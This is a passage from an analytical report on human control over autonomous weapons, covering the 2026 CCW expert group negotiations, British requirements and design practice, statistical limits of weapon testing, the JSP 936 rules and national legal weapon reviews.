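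Delegates also disagreed about what must remain possible after activation. One proposal would have required people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The objection is good for air defence but less convincing for a weapon that searches a road for six hours, which leaves time to intervene if someone is watching and the communications work. Singapore's example could justify an exception for fast defensive systems, but it does not show that the general requirement is unworkable.

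Participants also disagreed about whether all the measures should be required. The ICRC wanted all of them as a minimum, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration and in places required only that users "can" apply a limit. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural", and that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. If every measure is optional, a state could satisfy the text by pointing to whichever touchpoints it already has.

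### The September 2026 elements

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair summarised the contents a few days later at the preparatory meeting, whose transcript is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. They also include measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle", so the adopted text covers both use and the stages before it.

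The final version's provisions on the earlier stages were weaker than those in the drafts. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that he had removed the paragraph on manufacture. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but he feared "should" would dilute existing obligations. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

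On this point, the later text kept only a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That understanding is relevant to any commander who has to judge an attack, but a commander can rely on it only if somebody has designed and tested the weapon well. The earlier drafts were more explicit about design and testing.

Britain had argued for some of the changes. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on reviews and testing, it asked that reviews of modified weapons depend on whether a change was "material", and suggested using simulations only when necessary. It also wanted training across the chain of command, particularly for those operating the weapons. The chair's draft of 3 September used "material" throughout, and Britain called that draft "clearer and more concise". Britain said this before the final negotiations,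 so it does not show that Britain welcomed the later deletions.

The adopted characterisation also matters for the lifecycle account because it covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Work by ministers, designers or reviewers therefore does not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. Britain's own category of "fully autonomous" weapons instead depends on whether human involvement was appropriate to the context.

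The chair recorded a further understanding about weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The phrase refers to a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects to strike, the weapon remains within the characterisation. An order to strike any hot-engined vehicle on the road would seem to be such a case. The distinction gives weight to a choice that people make for a particular attack, but it only helps to define the weapons and does not set how much control people must have over them.

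Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points to another difficulty. The Group's text describes a combination of weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required functional integration. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it. The combination can change with the circumstances, so people may be unable to determine in advance what the complete weapon system will be. This is a problem for any account that relies on early touchpoints, because designers and testers may have examined every component without examining the combination that carries out an attack.

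Despite the consensus, governments understood the control provisions differently. Before adoption, Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control "at every phase" of a weapon's use. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL but wanted states to decide its forms and methods. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

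### The mandate to 2028

The Group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the Group's results and could win broad support. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol.

The United States went into the November conference proposing a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Mediafax's *Roboți ucigași. ONU vrea reguli privind armele autonome până în 2028* reports that almost 100 states supported opening negotiations on a binding ban. The United States was among those that opposed a negotiating mandate. The compromise gives the Group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form.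 A News notes that a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

The compromise sets a timetable for an instrument but does not settle at which stages people must exercise control. The Group still has to decide whether judgement at activation is enough for a weapon that may search for hours, or whether someone must remain able to stop it. It also has to decide which work at earlier stages should be required, and whether that work can make up for weaker control during an attack. It can start from the September elements, but any state can reopen them and any party can block a more precise answer.

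## Political direction, requirements and design

The first decisions about a weapon come years before anyone uses it. Ministers decide whether they want autonomy, officials and engineers write the requirements, and designers build the weapon. By the time a commander receives the heat-seeking weapon from the earlier example, these people have decided what it responds to, which settings the commander can change, and whether anyone can call it back. They made these decisions without knowing which road it would search. Boardman and McNeish describe this work in detail in their 2024 paper for Dstl. The Ministry of Defence sponsored their research, but they note that the paper does not represent the ministry's views or policy.

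### Deciding whether to want autonomy

The lifecycle starts with a decision on what the United Kingdom called "the overall requirement for autonomy". Ministers might conclude, for example, that the army needs a weapon that can find armoured vehicles without a radio link, because an enemy could jam the link. A future commander could then attack when communications fail, but probably nobody could watch the weapon or stop it, so the commander would have to rely on limits set before activation.

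Political direction has its greatest effect when a government refuses to acquire a weapon. If it decides not to acquire autonomous weapons that target people, its commanders will have none to use. A decision to acquire a weapon settles much less about any later attack, because ministers cannot know, for example, how many civilian lorries will be on the same road as the tanks being targeted.

Political limits are also easier to lift than technical ones. Boardman and McNeish note that governments routinely revise policy and doctrine, and they recommend regular reviews of how the changes affect human control. A minister could quickly withdraw a rule against using the weapon near towns, perhaps during a war. Changing a two-hour search limit built into the weapon would require at least new software, and probably new tests. In its 2022 proposal for a manual, Britain asked who should test or challenge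 such policies, and when.

### Writing control into a requirement

A project team next turns the policy into requirements, which are statements of what the weapon must do or be, precise enough to test. The team bases them on the users' needs, the expected setting, and the relevant law and policy. Engineers then design the weapon to meet the requirements, and testers later check it against the same list, so an omission can go unnoticed in both design and testing. For example, if no requirement mentions recalling the weapon after launch, a contractor can fulfil the contract with a weapon that nobody can recall. Britain's 2022 outline includes the question of whether project teams are "empowered to challenge" what they have been told to build. Such challenges would be one way to catch omissions.

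Human control is harder to specify than range or weight. The NATO research group HFM-330, which included Boardman, started from a working description in which people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not want, immediately or later. An earlier description by Boardman and Butcher had mentioned only enabling "the best possible operational outcomes", so the group added the prevention of harm. Neither version mentions attacks or the law, and "influence" is a weak requirement, since a commander who can shorten a weapon's search from six hours to five has influenced it but may still have no say in whether it strikes a bus.

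The group measured control along six dimensions from an earlier NATO team, each a matter of degree, and drafted sample requirements for each. The table shows them as Boardman and McNeish present them.

| Dimension | What it measures | What the system "shall" provide |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How far the user can choose among all the possible courses of action | "[sufficient freedom of choice]" to affect the system's behaviour |
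| Ability to affect behaviour | Whether the user has the means to change what the system does, in real time or through limits set in advance | "[sufficient functionality]" to affect its behaviour, and a way to constrain its effects, for example by time, area or permitted action |
| Time | Whether the user has time to take in information, decide and act | "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system, predict its behaviour, decide and act |
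| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the user's picture of the surroundings is | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the present situation, and of the likely future one in which the system will act unsupervised |
| Understanding of the system | How well the user understands the system's state, its information and the reasons for its recommendations | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the system's state |
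| Prediction | How well the user can foresee the system's behaviour in different circumstances | Information for predicting behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]", along with suitable training environments |

Nearly all the dimensions concern the user. Boardman and McNeish call specification, development and testing "critical enablers" of human involvement during use, so in their account good design enables the operator or commander to exercise control but does not replace them. Their position is more definite than that of the British papers for the Group, which often list the stages side by side.

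"Shall" is the usual word for a requirement that a product must meet before the customer accepts it. It is less contentious here than in the Geneva drafts, partly because the square brackets leave the difficult part open. Boardman and McNeish explain that each project must replace the brackets with measurable criteria based on its own analysis. Some terms outside the brackets are just as open. The requirements refer to "appropriately trained" people without defining the training. They also suggest "one or more" constraints on time, area or action, so a weapon with a timer and no geographical limit could meet them.

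### Filling a blank

The requirement about time shows what a project would have to do. With an invented figure in place of the brackets, and slightly shortened, it could read:

> The system SHALL provide at least 45 seconds for an appropriately trained operator to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict its behaviour, decide whether to intervene, and carry out that decision.

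Even with a number, nobody could test this yet. The team would have to say when the 45 seconds begin. If they begin when the weapon detects a hot engine, a lorry travelling at 60 km/h will cover 750 metres in that time. The weapon must be able to follow it for that distance, and the operator needs a current view throughout, since the lorry may drive into a village. Any delay in the radio link leaves the operator less time to think. The team would also have to decide how many weapons one operator may watch, because two alerts at once would leave about half the time for each. Finally, the team would need to set a pass mark, such as the share of operators who must manage the task at night or in heavy traffic.

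Boardman and McNeish expect the acceptance tests to involve users in live or simulated settings. Suppose such tests showed that operators usually needed 70 seconds, another invented figure. The team could ask for a sensor with a longer range or give each operator fewer weapons. Both would cost money. It could also accept a less complete understanding of the situation as "sufficient", at no immediate cost. This apparent engineering compromise would determine how much thought goes into a later strike.

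When nobody supervises a weapon, the requirement about time is easy to meet, because the commander may have hours to think before activating it. The requirement about the likely future situation is harder to specify. For a six-hour search, the project would have to state how accurately the commander must foresee the traffic on the road, including any buses, and how anyone could provide that information. A team would probably struggle to defend a single accuracy figure for every road on which the weapon might operate.

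### Dividing the tasks

The requirements also guide the division of tasks between people and the machine. Engineers and specialists in human performance break the job into tasks such as finding an object, identifying it, deciding to strike and stopping an attack, then assign each task to people, the machine or both.

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) reproduces Sharkey's (2014) five-level scale of human control over attacks. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and waits for a person's approval. At the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the strike. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement.

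Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the operator does nothing, even though a person sees the target in both cases. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a weapon that waits only for a veto attacks, unless the designers have added a rule to prevent it. The designers choose this default, and the commander may be unable to change it.

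Giving more tasks to a machine does not always reduce control. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes research on reconnaissance drones. The operators wanted to "fly the camera" rather than attend to steering, so designers chose interfaces that removed direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Without that distraction, the operators could concentrate on what to look at. The example supports automating a weapon's steering more than it supports automating the choice of target, because these operators still made the equivalent choice of what to look at.

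The division of tasks between operator and machine can also change during development, as engineers find that the machine performs some task faster. Boardman and McNeish want projects to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in its own right, and to manage it through regular reviews of the division of tasks and the results of usability tests. Without such reviews, a series of reasonable technical changes could leave the operator only watching, even though nobody had decided that this was acceptable.

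### Training data and target profiles

Designers also determine what the weapon will treat as a target. For a simple target profile, they can specify a range of engine temperatures. For a profile based on machine learning, they collect sensor recordings, label each object as a target or not, and adjust a model until its output matches the labels. The model may end up relying on patterns the designers did not intend. If most of the tanks in the recordings were in open fields and most of the lorries were on roads, the model may identify tanks partly by the fields around them. If the recordings included no ambulances, the designers have little basis for predicting how the weapon will respond to one.

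Boardman and McNeish include the selection of "context appropriate training data" among the measures that support human control. But engineers may not yet know the context, since a war can begin somewhere for which nobody has collected data.

People need to understand a weapon's target profiles, and UNA-UK is particularly concerned about this where AI and machine learning are involved. One likely reason is that a commander can read a temperature range and think about what else would fit it, but even the engineers cannot read a learned profile that way, because it consists of a very large number of numerical values. The commander has to rely on what testers found, and on their having tried the right objects.

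Designers decide whether a commander can change a weapon's target profile. In 2020 the chair of the Group, in a summary that Puscas quotes, listed target profiles, duration and area among the constraints that an operator or commander might apply "in individual attacks". They can constrain the profile only if designers have provided several profiles or some way of narrowing one. A weapon that offers a choice between "tanks only" and "all armoured vehicles" lets the commander match the profile to the operation, but only from the options that engineers have defined. With a single fixed profile, the commander can still choose the area and duration if the weapon allows it, or decline to use the weapon.

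### The interface

The operator learns about the weapon and gives it instructions through an interface, such as a screen with controls. Puscas writes that an interface should allow the operator to observe the system's state, predict its behaviour and direct it. Designers decide what information the interface shows and which commands it offers. If they provide no abort command, an operator who sees that an attack has become unlawful cannot stop it.

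The designers' choice of what to leave off the screen also matters. Suppose the display for the heat-seeking weapon shows only objects that match the target profile. The operator would see hot engines but not a column of refugees on foot, whose body heat does not match. Showing the whole scene could let the operator notice the refugees, but it would need a better sensor and a faster link, and would make the display harder to follow.

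In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, after misidentifying it as a fighter. Puscas attributes the misidentification to a poorly designed display that made the controllers think the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was not. She adds that the crew trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge it. One incident cannot show how much each cause contributed, but it does show that a human decision to fire offers little protection if the people making it are mistaken about the target. Design choices made years earlier may contribute to such mistakes.

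The 2012 version of the American directive on autonomy in weapons requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", provide traceable feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Like "[sufficient time]", "readily understandable" needs a measure. Puscas also warns against reading the phrase as a demand for simplicity, since many experts believe a simple display only hides a system's complexity from the user. A light marked "target confirmed" is easy to understand, but it does not show the operator why the weapon reached that result or how often it is wrong.

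Older interfaces tended to show what engineers considered essential. In what Puscas calls human-centred design, the team starts from how operators work, tests versions with them, and revises the design repeatedly. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre suggested that interfaces could keep operators mentally engaged by requiring them to search for defined objects or letting them explore anomalies. Such measures may help an operator who is supervising the weapon. If nobody watches the weapon after the commander launches it, the interface must help mainly before launch, by making clear what the chosen settings will allow the weapon to do.

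### Umbrello's case for control through design

Boardman and McNeish cite Umbrello for the view that control over a system's design is more stringent than control during use. Umbrello starts from a conventional air strike described by Ekelhof (2019). A pilot flies at night, through cloud and heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. Specialists have already confirmed the target, estimated the civilian harm and chosen satellite-guided bombs. The pilot cannot see the compound, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, which then guide themselves. Umbrello concludes that the pilot lacks the "cognitive clarity and awareness" that the NGO Article 36 expects of someone in control. In his view, the armed forces as an organisation control the strike through the work of many people, most of it done before take-off.

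Umbrello takes two conditions for human control from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise that others may have legitimate moral reactions to those effects and to that person's role. A commander with a kill switch may not meet the tracing condition, because they may see what the weapon is doing without understanding why. Umbrello argues that control through design is stricter because it requires more than a person's presence. If designers, programmers or the armed forces understand the system and it responds to their reasons, they can have control even when the commander does not.

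The first part of this argument is convincing, and Roff and Moyes make the same point with their example of the "fire" button. But this does not show that a designer's understanding is enough. One engineer who understands the weapon can satisfy the tracing condition even if the commander who launches it does not understand it. The engineer knows how the weapon generally responds to hot engines, while the commander may know that farmers drive to market along a particular road on Thursdays. A lawful attack may depend on someone combining these two pieces of knowledge, but the condition does not require anyone to have both.

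The tracking condition is more demanding. The presence of refugees is a moral reason not to strike, but a weapon that reacts only to engine heat cannot respond to that reason. The people who use the weapon therefore have to respond, by keeping it away from the road or by watching and stopping it. Umbrello accepts that design and operational planning are both necessary, and warns that design without operations is "impotent and potentially recalcitrant".

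He also acknowledges that planning may not be enough for weapons on the ground, which will often meet changing situations even within the area set for them. He suggests designing them to be as responsive as possible to the reasons and intentions of the people in command, perhaps including an officer on the ground. If a reason arises only after launch, however, the weapon can respond to it only if the officer knows about the change and can still communicate with the weapon, or if designers have anticipated the change.

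### What designers cannot know

This limit leads to the main objection to relying on design, which is that designers settle how a weapon will behave in types of situation but cannot judge which civilians are present on a given day. They might, for example, program the weapon not to strike a vehicle within 200 metres of a building. That rule would spare many civilians, and the weapon would apply it as consistently at the end of a long night as at the beginning. But it would also spare a tank beside an empty barn and permit a strike on one in a field full of harvest workers. Designers could add a rule about fields, but that would only cover another type of case. They still could not weigh the expected harm against what destroying that tank would achieve that day. Britain's own 2022 proposal leaves that judgement to the person who decides on the attack.

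Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a related criticism of a Dutch approach, which they consider too permissive, in which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. If they are right, the criticism applies even more strongly to designers, who know less about the operation than planners do. But they also reject overly restrictive standards, and their argument does not require someone to watch every strike. They object to applying any single formula to all weapons and uses.

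The objection is weaker where situations of the same type differ little. A system that defends a ship against incoming missiles in an empty stretch of ocean will meet few civilian objects that fit its target profile, so designers can settle more questions in advance. The heat-seeking weapon on a public road is at the other extreme, because the traffic changes by the hour. The *Vincennes* was at sea when it shot down an airliner, so even at sea somebody has to know whether the area is empty.

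## Testing and legal review

Designers predict how a weapon will behave, and testers check the prediction by measuring what the weapon does in conditions they have chosen. Military lawyers use those measurements to decide whether the armed forces may use the weapon, and within what limits. Nearly all of this happens before anyone has planned an attack, so testers and lawyers, like designers, consider types of situation, not a specific one, but they can give a commander evidence rather than just a prediction.

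### What a test result tells a commander

Engineers call this work test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces measurements, such as how often the heat-seeking weapon detects a tank at two kilometres, and evaluation means judging whether those measurements are good enough. Verification checks whether the weapon meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A weapon can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements left something out.

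The test results hold only for certain conditions. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), the UK Ministry of Defence document that contains the main British rules on military AI, calls these conditions the "operational design domain". For the heat-seeking weapon, the domain might be dry, open country in daylight, at temperatures between 5 and 30 degrees. The ministry requires teams to demonstrate performance across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases, and to show that the system behaves safely when it meets something outside it. Testers could, for instance, drive lorries past the weapon on a 38-degree afternoon and check that it does not fire.

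A commander can use such findings to limit an attack. If the trials show that the weapon confuses buses with armoured vehicles at dusk, the commander can set it to stop before sunset. Without the trials, the commander could still set a time limit but would not know which hours were dangerous. Testing gives control only if the findings reach the commander in a usable form and the weapon has a setting for acting on them. JSP 936 addresses both conditions by requiring teams to explain the operating context to operators and to have measures that limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function.

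Testing matters even more for a weapon that uses machine learning, because nobody can read its target profile directly. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain a single decision by such a system, but argues that people can still understand "the overall level of risk". That may be enough for deciding whether to buy a weapon, but it is less useful to a commander judging a particular attack, who wants to know, for example, how the weapon will respond to the lorries on one road.

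### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose testers run 300 trials in which a civilian vehicle drives past the weapon, and the weapon never attacks. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since a weapon that attacks one civilian vehicle in a thousand would probably get the same result. The testers need to know the highest error rate that could plausibly produce 300 trials without an attack.

If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of a wrong engagement, the chance of no errors in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such test series would include at least one error, so testers who see none can exclude a higher rate with 95% confidence. The general form of this result is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after *n* trials without an error at about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm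 of 0.05 is about −3.

Testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single error in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit also applies only to what the testers sampled. If 30 of the 300 vehicles were buses, the limit for buses alone would be nearly 10%. It also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers ran 30 trials on each of ten days, and the weapon's errors depended almost entirely on the weather. Trials on the same day would then tend to succeed or fail together, so the testers would have closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the limit would be about 26%.

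Even with a sound figure for a weapon's failure rate, reviewers must still decide whether the weapon is good enough. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time could pass a legal review, and report that practitioners see no simple answer. Much depends on the kind of failure, since overlooking 5% of tanks makes a weapon less useful, while attacking 5% of the buses it encounters endangers civilians. That danger grows with the number of buses.

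One possible benchmark for a weapon is whatever it replaces. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence lets teams argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the technology or human decisions it replaces. Boulanin and colleagues found that participants in the Geneva talks disagreed about this. Some thought that a comparison with human performance might favour automated targeting, while others wanted to tolerate less failure from machines than from people. A fair comparison would also be hard to set up, because a soldier who is unsure about a vehicle can wait or ask someone.

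### When the battlefield differs from the trials

The 1% limit assumes that the vehicles and surroundings in combat resemble those in the trials. If the weapon was tested in a desert and the war is in a farming valley, it will encounter tractors, grain dryers and burning stubble. The 300 trials put no limit on its error rate there. Running 3,000 trials in the desert would only measure the desert rate more precisely.

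Testers can try more kinds of terrain, or use computer simulations to cover more situations at lower cost. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, and technical experts cited by Boulanin and colleagues accept that nobody can model every variable in the environment. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, therefore concludes that unforeseeable civilian harm may occur despite rigorous review and careful use.

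An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives, so the army updates the software.

The 300 trials tested the version before the update. The new one may recognise a tank covered in tyres but also attack a lorry carrying tyres to a garage. Retraining can also make a model lose an ability, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The ministry therefore requires teams to test both existing and new behaviour after an update. Unless they can show that the change could not have affected how the weapon treats civilian vehicles, they must restart the trial count from zero. This may be easy to show for a change to the battery display, but it is hard for a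 learned model, in which a small adjustment can alter many outputs.

### What JSP 936 requires

The ministry's rules apply to AI in personnel software as well as in weapons, and to every stage from the first concept to disposal. They use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Developers must keep three sets of data separate: one for training the model, one for deciding when to stop training, and one that a separate team uses to verify the result. This prevents a model from passing only because the test data was used to develop it. But the ministry only recommends collecting the verification data separately, and only where possible. If all three sets come from the same desert, the separate team may not discover that the weapon will fail in a valley.

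Once a system is in service, people must monitor its surroundings and performance at an "appropriate" rate, and must withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. If the heat-seeking weapon has no radio link, nobody can monitor or withdraw it between launch and strike, so monitoring can only inform the next mission.

The UK Ministry of Defence also forbids teams from adopting AI if too much uncertainty remains after testing. But a team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt the requirement if it assesses and manages the added risk. Projects with the most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior official, or in exceptional cases to ministers. This has the advantage that an identifiable person accepts the risk, but that person accepts it for a whole range of uses and will usually know no more than the testers about any one of them.

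The UK Ministry of Defence has not yet fully implemented its rules. When it issued them, it called them an ideal end state and noted that many of the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) said implementation was at "a formative stage". Each part of the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who sets up governance and submits an annual statement of assurance but does not test or certify systems themselves. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion aid made with Dstl. Outsiders can therefore see that monitoring must be "appropriate" but may not learn how a project team interpreted the word.

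Sari and Evans, in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, criticise the ministry for publishing detailed ethical guidance on military AI but very little on the law. JSP 936 supports their complaint, as its passage on legal considerations is three paragraphs long and mainly tells teams to seek advice. Sari and Evans add that industry now does much of the development and has no duty to ensure that its products comply with the law of armed conflict. This leaves much of the legal work to the ministry's own lawyers.

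### How Britain reviews a weapon

Reviewers should reject a weapon if international law would prohibit its use in all circumstances, for example because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. Cases like the heat-seeking weapon are more likely, where use might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful on a busy road. Reviewers can approve such a weapon with limits on its use.

The treaty does not prescribe a procedure for reviewing weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) explains that serving military lawyers conduct the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham, the ministry's think tank. They come from the navy, army and air force, usually for three years. The centre is independent of the three services' chains of command, so an army officer who wants a weapon cannot order its lawyers to approve it, although the centre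 is still part of the ministry that is buying the weapon.

The lawyers review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. At the first review they can raise a concern before the ministry has spent much on the design, and by the last they should have the trial results. For an urgent purchase during a war, they can give their advice orally and write it up later.

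The reviewing lawyers require all relevant documents from the procurement team, including results from live firing and computer models, and list this evidence in footnotes to their advice. One lawyer drafts the review, and the procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer then reviews the draft, and both lawyers must sign it. The procurement team's check is useful, but the team has an interest in seeing its weapon approved. The 2016 description does not specify who must run the trials. Boulanin and colleagues report that the ICRC recommends independent information, although some governments may be unable to afford their own testing.

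British legal reviews cover munitions, sights, data links and software for processing target data, as well as new uses of old equipment. This matters for autonomous weapons because the software that selects a target may be on a different machine from the missile.

Governments disagree about which rules a reviewer should apply. Some think the review should cover distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Others reply that nearly any weapon can be misused, and that the user is responsible for following those rules. Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to defend a strict separation between reviewing an autonomous weapon and judging how it is used, because design choices settle part of the targeting decision long before anyone uses the weapon. They recommend that reviewers consider these rules. Doing so could also give commanders better advice on where and when to use the weapon.

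Boulanin and colleagues also ask whether a reviewer should examine the weapon's ability to comply with IHL or the user's ability to employ it lawfully. Under Britain's 2022 proposal, the duty to take precautions cannot pass to the system, which suggests that the reviewer should examine the user's ability. On that view, a low error rate is not enough for approval, and the reviewer also has to ask whether a commander could understand and limit the weapon well enough to judge an attack.

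### From approval to rules of engagement

The conditions in a legal opinion can restrain the use of a weapon only if they reach the people who use it. Goldie told Parliament that the lawyers' assessments feed into instructions for use and into authorities for particular systems. From there, the conditions should pass into rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and how forces may use force. In 2022 the United Kingdom left open how best to do this, and how states could ensure that a learning system "does not exceed authorities".

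Suppose the reviewers approve the heat-seeking weapon only where civilian traffic is light, because the trials left some doubt about lorries. The staff who draft the rules of engagement could turn this into a number, such as fewer than five civilian vehicles an hour during the past week. Somebody would have to count the vehicles, and a market day could make last week's count useless. If the staff copy the phrase instead, each commander will decide what "light" means, perhaps without having seen the trial results that led to the restriction.

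Engineers can design a weapon not to operate outside an approved area or temperature range, so that a commander in a hurry cannot overlook those limits. But this works only for conditions the weapon can measure, and a sensor that detects hot engines may not show how many of them are civilian. JSP 936 requires a clear definition of the approved domain and notes that teams may need to assess how a system affects rules of engagement. It leaves each project to decide how to enforce the limits.

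### When the weapon changes

In its 2022 outline, Britain also asked whether machine learning makes a new review necessary. The UK Ministry of Defence had partly answered this in 2016, when it wrote that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. By that standard, lawyers should review a weapon again if learning changes what it can do.

It is hard to know when a change to a weapon has altered its use or capability. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states and experts would require a new review if a software change affects how IHL applies to the weapon. But somebody has to classify the update before deciding how thoroughly to test it, and testing may be the only way to learn what the update did. Britain's 2026 request to limit new reviews to "material" changes is compatible with its 2016 rule if an immaterial change does not alter the weapon's use or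 capability. The request also gives more influence to whoever decides which changes are material.

The tyre scenario shows why armed forces might want that latitude. If the enemy changes its disguise every week and every update needs a full review, the army may spend much of the war with weapons that cannot find tanks. Skipping the reviews would mean attacking with software that no lawyer has considered. Britain's provision for oral advice saves writing time, but the advice still depends on trials, which take just as long.

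Lawyers could perhaps approve a range of changes in advance. They might let engineers add new disguises to the target profile as long as the weapon still passes a fixed test with civilian vehicles, and require a new review for anything else. This would be quick, but the test would have to include the vehicles civilians drive in the war zone. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests learning from cyber weapons, which also keep changing, to decide what should trigger a review of a learning system.

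Engineers who retrain a weapon between missions can test the new version before it is used, but nobody can test the version that will carry out a strike if the weapon is still learning during the mission. Several states have told the Group that a weapon must not learn in ways that let it override a commander's limits. Boulanin and colleagues found that learning that stops short of this had received too little attention.

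Britain can reply that the lifecycle account it set out in 2024 already covers changes after a weapon enters service, and the rules in JSP 936 on retesting and monitoring give this reply some support. It is a good answer to the charge that Britain relies on a single early approval. But a rule requiring checks on updated weapons helps in a particular attack only if the check takes place before the attack. When the enemy adapts within days, commanders will be under pressure to use an updated weapon before it has been checked.

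### Reviewing the capacity for human control

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the NGO Article 36 proposed that reviewers assess whether a weapon permits meaningful human control. Some governments argued at the time that national reviews made a new treaty unnecessary, while others wanted a binding duty to keep human control. The NGO favoured a treaty to create that duty, with reviews to help states carry it out.

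It drafted questions for reviewers to ask, including what besides the intended targets fits the target profile, and whether commanders can limit the area and period of operation tightly enough to evaluate the strikes that may follow. Other questions concern what the weapon reports back after activation, whether a commander can then change its settings or switch it off, and who is accountable for its technical performance. The answers affect one another. For example, a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter period of operation than one with a narrow profile.

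The NGO also wanted a new review when software changes or when existing components are connected in a new way. Its example was an armed drone under direct human control that is reconfigured to take targeting instructions from a separate computer. The wider system would then need a new review, even though the drone itself is the same.

This proposal would make reviews much more informative about individual attacks. A reviewer who asks only whether the weapon could ever be lawful may approve it because it could be used lawfully in an empty desert. Under the NGO's proposal, the reviewer has to ask what a commander would know and could do in the places where the armed forces expect to use the weapon. However, Article 36 acknowledges that its questions draw no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, so two governments could give the same answers about the same weapon and reach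 opposite conclusions.

British policy already covers some of these questions. JSP 936 requires an account of where humans are involved and who is accountable in every agreed context of use, and teams must re-examine that account when the context changes. The ministry could ask its lawyers to apply the NGO's list without waiting for a treaty. But the NGO argues that reviewers have no specific basis for requiring these assessments unless the law itself demands human control. A minister can change a policy, and a weapon can breach policy without being illegal.

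### What a review cannot cover

Reviews are national procedures with no international oversight or agreed standards, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, so a weapon that one country rejects may pass in another. Most of the results are also secret, so outsiders have to trust that the reviews work. The 2016 British paper describes the procedure but does not report how many weapons the lawyers have rejected or restricted, and the ministry explains that reviews contain classified information about how weapons perform.

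States could be more open about their legal reviews without revealing secrets. Britain hosted a forum in 2015 at which fourteen states compared their procedures. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) suggests that states could share how they conduct reviews, when in a system's life they do so, and which standards they apply. It also argues that reviews are essential but insufficient, partly because methods developed for older weapons do not transfer easily to AI. If a government published its standards, others could judge whether it asks the right questions, but they still could not tell whether it answered them honestly.

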